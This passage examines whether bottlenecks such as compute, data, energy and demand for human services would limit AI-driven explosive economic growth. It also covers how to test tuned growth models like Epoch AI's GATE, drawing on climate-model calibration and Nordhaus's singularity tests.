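AI research needs computing power for experiments. About 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the debate over whether this need will slow progress. Advocates of fast progress say that AI researchers will design much better experiments. Sceptics reply that once experiments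 are as good as they can be, progress must slow down, because each new idea takes more computing power to find than the last. That reply assumes a fixed stock of chips, which isn't the case in a growing economy, so this bottleneck is a bigger obstacle to a sudden jump in software than to growth over several decades.

AI researchers don't agree about which bottleneck matters most. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews, but some interviewees saw them as an engineering problem and others as a possible barrier to explosive growth. One thought data would set the limit on self-improvement. Two others said AI could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

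The evidence on data is just as divided. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite another group, which finds that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the data they have. If the second group is right, data may never become a serious bottleneck.

Erdil and Besiroglu thought the difficulty of research was very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because automated production could cause it anyway. That reasoning still holds for output, but not for the research route alone, where one 2026 calculation puts the feedback loop below its threshold and the other puts the loop almost exactly at the threshold.

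### Demand for human service

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. They may also keep preferring human therapists, teachers and carers, and better AI wouldn't change that if the point of the service is that a person provides it. The preference would then be a cap on growth that investment can't relieve.

Erdil and Besiroglu think such preferences might cover 5% to 10% of current tasks. The 3.6-fold gain in the 5% example is probably too low here, because many displaced workers could take up this kind of work. The 72-fold gain is more accurate, and would allow about 16 years of 30% growth. Human service is therefore more likely to end an explosion than to prevent one. But retraining takes time, and if workers moved slowly, the gains might arrive too gradually for growth to reach 30%.

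World output could also stop growing while production of chips, energy and weapons still increased very quickly. If machines made nearly everything except services performed by humans almost free, people would spend most of their income on those services, and measured growth would follow the supply of them. A modeller who cares about chips, energy or weapons should report their output separately.

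### Energy and chips

A shortage of power stations or chip factories can hold back AI completely while it lasts, but companies can build more of both, so how much the shortage matters depends mainly on how fast they can build. China's economy has grown by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that doubling the highest of these rates is not far-fetched when AI can help with the building. In their model, investment delays of a few years lower growth only slightly.

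The stock of AI chips has recently grown many times faster than explosive growth would require, but from a small base. If spending on chips started at 1% of world output and doubled every year, it would exceed world output within seven years. Well before then, the supply of chips could grow only as fast as the economy and improvements in chips allowed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the possibility that AI investment will "run out of GDP" as one of the stronger arguments against an acceleration.

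Delays in moving data between chips during training are worth testing in GATE because they act directly on automation. Epoch AI cites work suggesting that these delays could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 operations, counting gains from better software. With the largest software gains GATE allows, and as much help as possible from letting trained systems work longer, the requirement falls to about 10^30, which is still within the range where the delays could become severe. If the lower end of that range is right and nobody finds a way around the delays, full automation could be out of reach in GATE however many chips the world builds.

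### Natural resources

The arithmetic of the 5% example applies to any fixed input that earns 5% of income, including land and minerals. With σ = 0.3, output could rise to only 3.6 times its current level if the supply can't increase. But most of the supply isn't in use yet. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. If the usable supply grew a hundredfold, the cap would rise to 360 times current output, enough for 22 years of 30% annual growth.

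How fast people can bring new land and energy into use may matter more than the total amount available. If the supply of an essential resource grows by 10% a year, output can't grow at 30% for long unless the economy needs about 15% less of that resource per unit of output each year. *From AGI to ASI* treats rising demand for energy, rare earths and building sites as a possible obstacle, and suggests that efficiency gains from AI research could offset it.

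Erdil and Besiroglu also tried to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farming societies, and they count one new bottleneck over that period, the slowdown in population growth. From this they calculated a 40% chance that another would appear before growth became a further ten times faster. They settled on a lower figure, partly because replacing human workers with digital ones could produce a burst of growth first. A single case is very little to base a probability on, but their 40% is higher than the rating they gave to any bottleneck they named.

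## Testing the amended model on data it was not fitted to

An amended growth model will usually match the past because the modeller adjusted it until it did. A modeller could reproduce US growth of 2% a year by assuming a shortage of researchers, a shortage of land or slow courts, so the match is little evidence for any one of them. Better evidence comes from data that could have contradicted the model.

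### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

*Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) uses planets to illustrate the philosopher John Worrall's rule against double-counting. Seen from Earth, planets sometimes appear to loop backwards. Astronomers refined Ptolemy's theory, which puts the Earth at the centre, specifically to reproduce these loops, whereas in Copernicus's theory they follow from the basic geometry. On Worrall's view, the loops support Copernicus's general theory, but within Ptolemy's theory they only favour one version over others.

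The rule works well in simple cases. Steele and Werndl invent two equations, each with three unknown numbers, and four observations. The first three observations only set the unknown numbers, and both equations can fit them perfectly. One equation then predicts 10 for the fourth observation, and the other predicts about 11.1. The fourth observation is 10, which refutes the second equation.

But the rule is too strict in general, as Steele and Werndl argue using Bayesian probability in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013). Suppose two growth models each have one adjustable number, with ten equally plausible settings. Six of the first model's settings give steady growth of 2%, but only one of the second model's does. Both models can be tuned to fit a historical record of steady 2% growth, but that record was six times as likely under the first model. It therefore favours the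 first model by six to one, even though the modeller also used it for tuning. If each model has just one setting that fits, the record can still favour the first model, provided earlier evidence made the fitting setting more plausible in the first model than in the second.

The mistake is to count the evidence twice and report odds of 36 to one. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring and some hair at the crime scene, then becomes more certain because the same earring and hair fit the theory.

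Steele and Werndl are right in principle, but their calculation requires knowing how many settings would have failed and how plausible each one was before anyone looked at the data. Growth modellers rarely report either. Every growth economist already knows about the 2%, so it is hard to say which settings they would have chosen without it. A forecast made in advance avoids this difficulty.

Modellers can also hold back part of the data, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the part they held back. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts. The philosophers Steele and Werndl accept in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (2016) that this method supports part of the intuition in favour of fresh data.

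We can try a small version of this test on the weak-links model. ChatGPT's estimates for Jones and Tonetti put the automated share of tasks at 33% in 1950 and 55% in 1975, so the human share shrank by about 1.6% a year. Continuing that trend from 1975 would have predicted an automated share of 79% in 2023, very close to ChatGPT's estimate of 81%. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT estimated all the years with hindsight and may have smoothed the trend. Capital's share of income was 35% in 1950 and 33% in both 1975 and 2000, so a model fitted to those years would probably have missed the rise to 42% by 2023.

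Holding back data doesn't help if the future works differently from the past. Some climate scientists doubt that past temperatures are much of a guide to a climate nobody has experienced, and Steele and Werndl point out that splitting the old data in two can't remove this doubt. An economy in which AI does most of the work would be just as unfamiliar. Past data may still favour one growth model over another, but that isn't enough reason to trust the favoured model, because both could be wrong in a way nobody has thought of.

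### A climate model tuned in the open

In 2013, scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology corrected several programming errors in their global climate model. The corrections raised the model's climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, from 3.5°C to about 7°C. Even before the corrections, the model had simulated more warming in the twentieth century than actually occurred.

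Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, explain how the team lowered the model's climate sensitivity. They aimed for 3 degrees and at one stage discussed rejecting anything above 4. Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months, so they used an overnight simulation of ten years of the atmosphere over seas 4 degrees warmer than usual. The most effective change was to make small tropical clouds mix faster with the surrounding air, which preserved more of the sunlight-reflecting low cloud as the planet warmed. Two other changes helped but caused problems elsewhere, such as too little Arctic sea ice or too little rain on tropical land. The finished model has a sensitivity of 2.77 degrees, according to *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2*, and closely follows the observed warming.

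Because the team disclosed all this, readers know not to treat the close match as a separate success or 2.77 degrees as an independent estimate of the Earth's sensitivity. Someone who averaged that figure with other models' results would partly be averaging in the team's target. Mauritsen and Roeckner themselves call matching past warming a "necessary, but insufficient" test.

They also checked whether a different repair would have worked. Aerosols, tiny particles that come partly from industry, cool the planet by an uncertain amount. In a simplified model, a sensitivity of 7 degrees produced about half a degree too much warming, and more than doubling the cooling from aerosols removed the excess. But the simulated planet was then too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s, because aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then levelled off while greenhouse gases kept rising. The timing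 of the warming therefore distinguished the two repairs, but total warming did not, and neither did the rate at which the planet was gaining heat in 2011, which was close to the measured value in both cases.

Growth modellers need the same kind of evidence, a pattern that differs between two bottlenecks that both give 2% growth. They also need to test their models against measurements, like the Hamburg team's thermometer records, rather than an opinion about growth in 2050.

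Tuning can also distort a whole field. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 climate-modelling centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30% said they ignored it. The two authors also note that earlier generations of models included fewer very sensitive ones than their calculations suggest. Modellers may have discarded some sensitive models, as the Hamburg team did with its 7-degree version. If economists likewise discard growth models that give 23%, agreement among the published models will make economists seem to know more than they do.

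### GATE's forecasts so far

In GATE's default run, the best plan was to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or roughly $16 trillion with the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty switched on. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta reported spending a combined $400 billion or so on buildings and equipment that year, not all of it for AI. Early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Even if everyone else in the world matched that $650 billion, the total would be only a little over 1% of world output. GATE's default plan would have used nearly all of the world's investment in everything, including houses and railways, which is about a quarter of output.

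World growth hasn't followed the default run either. The International Monetary Fund still forecasts growth of between 3% and 4% for 2026 and 2027, far below GATE's 23%, and US growth has also stayed in the low single digits.

The default run describes the best plan, not what investors will do, so this is a less clear failure than it looks. Epoch AI solves the model for a benevolent planner, partly to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. The 23% is therefore a forecast only if the world invests as the planner would. Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI blur this distinction when they call the 23% one of the model's "default growth predictions".

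Putting actual spending into GATE would be fairer, since its compute module can take any path of investment. A rough version of this test needs only a few numbers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives 12- to 15-fold annual growth in effective training compute.

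In GATE, training starts at 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025, and AI begins to automate tasks beyond the first 10% at 10^30.5. At the current pace, training would reach that level in 2029. Automation would pass 10% in 2027 if letting AI systems work longer on each problem makes up for as much of the shortfall in training as GATE allows. Until automation passes 10%, unlimited digital labour on those first tasks could raise output by at most about 19% in total, with the stock of ordinary capital unchanged.

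With actual spending, GATE is compatible with roughly ordinary growth up to now, so the growth figures for 2025 and 2026 are hardly evidence against it. But the same arithmetic also implies that, if the trends continue, AI should be able to do 40% to 77% of paid tasks by the start of 2031. If AI can do only 15% by then, GATE's account of automation is wrong, whatever investors did. Under higher estimates of progress in algorithms, AI would reach these levels sooner.

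### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus argued that the economic signs of an approaching singularity depend on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily, computing's share of business spending should rise as it gets cheaper, capital should earn a growing share of income, and productivity and wage growth should accelerate. If it can't easily replace them, computing's share of spending should fall as it gets cheaper, and the other inputs will hold back growth.

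Nordhaus ran seven tests, mostly on US data, and five of them showed no sign of an approaching singularity. The measures in the other two, one of which was capital's share of income, were moving in the direction expected before a singularity, but so slowly that he put one at least a century away.

Nordhaus's data predate today's AI models but can be partly updated with Jones and Tonetti's figures. Capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, and at that pace it would take almost another 150 years to reach 100%. The share of business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen since 2000, which also counts against an approaching singularity. On these two measures, his conclusion still held in the early 2020s.

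A singularity could still arrive even if the data failed his tests. In the faster version of the weak-links model, growth explodes before 2060 even if capital's share of income stays near 37%, as long as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Someone who watched only capital's share would get no warning. The tests also work only if the approach is gradual enough to show up as a trend. If AI became able to do whole jobs within a few years, decades of slow change would have been little help in predicting the timing.

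### Why output can't settle the question

Jones and Tonetti show that output can be uninformative about how many tasks people will keep. In the slower version of their model, which continues past patterns, output is "indistinguishable for the next 75 years" whether people keep 3% of tasks forever, keep a share that shrinks towards zero, or lose every task to machines.

People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If that share shrinks by 1.7% a year, it will take about 109 years to reach 3%, the share the model assumes machines can never do. The limit starts to matter only then. Automation speeds up in the model, so the wait would be somewhat shorter, but even a perfect record of output up to 2090 wouldn't show whether the 3% limit exists.

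It would be hard even to notice that growth was speeding up. If recessions and recoveries typically push annual growth two percentage points away from its trend, it would take about 64 years of growth at 2.5% to distinguish that rate clearly from 2%. The slower version reaches 2.5% only in 2075.

Past technologies give another reason not to rely on output. US growth stayed near 2% as electricity and computers spread, so a model that predicted a visible jump in output every time a technology improved would have been wrong repeatedly.

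The faster version is easier to test because it predicts growth above 6% by 2030. If growth is still 2% in 2030, machines across the economy are clearly not improving as fast as computers did. That would count against this version's timing, but it wouldn't rule out a later acceleration.

### Signals that should come earlier

If AI is going to transform growth, machines should start taking over tasks faster before output rises faster. ChatGPT's estimates imply that the human share of tasks shrank by 1.6% a year from 1950 to 1975, 1.9% from 1975 to 2000 and 1.7% from 2000 to 2023, with no sign of acceleration by the end. In the faster version of the weak-links model, the share shrinks by 4% a year, which would leave people doing about 14% of tasks by 2031, compared with 17% at the old rate. ChatGPT's estimates are probably too rough to detect a gap of three points, so this test needs much better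 measurements of the human share.

Productivity in AI research should respond sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports several measures, and the estimate of 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is below the 15% threshold, uses only one of them. The table treats each measure as the gain from the same 16-point improvement in Anthropic's Claude models.

| Measure | Reported gain | Gain per point |
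|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' own estimates, low end | 1.4 times | 2% |
| Technical workers' own estimates, high end | 2 times | 4% |
| Anthropic engineers' own estimates | 4 times | 9% |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times | 13% |
| Needed for a self-sustaining loop | about 12 times | 15% |

All the measures are below the threshold, and the closest one is lines of code, which is a poor measure of research. But the current gain may be higher than these averages. In one comparison of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and by April 2026 a newer model did so 64% of the time.

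Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee explosive growth either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could become very good at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at most paid work, so a sceptic about explosive economic growth could consistently accept a rapid acceleration in AI research.

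AI companies could make this signal far more useful by publishing data they already have. The paper recommends that they disclose the computing power behind each new model, their research spending (divided between staff, experiments and running AI researchers), and the share of technical advances that AI produces. It also proposes randomised trials to measure how much a better model helps researchers. Without this information, outsiders have to rely on surveys in which people may overestimate their own productivity.

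### What a modeller should publish

A reader can judge an amended model much better if the modeller publishes four things:

- **The run without amendments.** Readers can then see how much of the result comes from the additions, as they can with GATE. A sceptic who publishes only the version with bottlenecks hides the comparison.
- **Every add-on tried, including the ones that made no difference.** Suppose a modeller tries ten bottlenecks, and each has a one-in-ten chance of matching the data by luck. The chance that at least one matches is 65%. A reader who sees only the successful one can't tell that it had nine competitors.
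- **The target, and when the modeller chose it.** The Hamburg team published its 3-degree target and the limits it considered. A growth modeller might write, "We stopped adding bottlenecks when growth in 2027 fell below 5%." That sentence would be embarrassing, but it would tell readers not to treat low growth in 2027 as a finding.
- **A forecast that could fail, with a date and a probability.** Jack Clark of Anthropic gave one in May 2026, when he put a 60% chance on an AI system being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

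The rival models should also give clearly different probabilities for the forecast outcome. Suppose the amended model gives a 95% chance that world growth will be below 5% in 2028, and the original model, run with actual spending, gives 90%. If growth is below 5%, the odds shift towards the amended model by a factor of only 1.06. Suppose instead that the amended model gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do less than 30% of paid tasks in 2031, and the original gives 20%. If that forecast comes true, the odds shift towards the amended model by a factor of 4.
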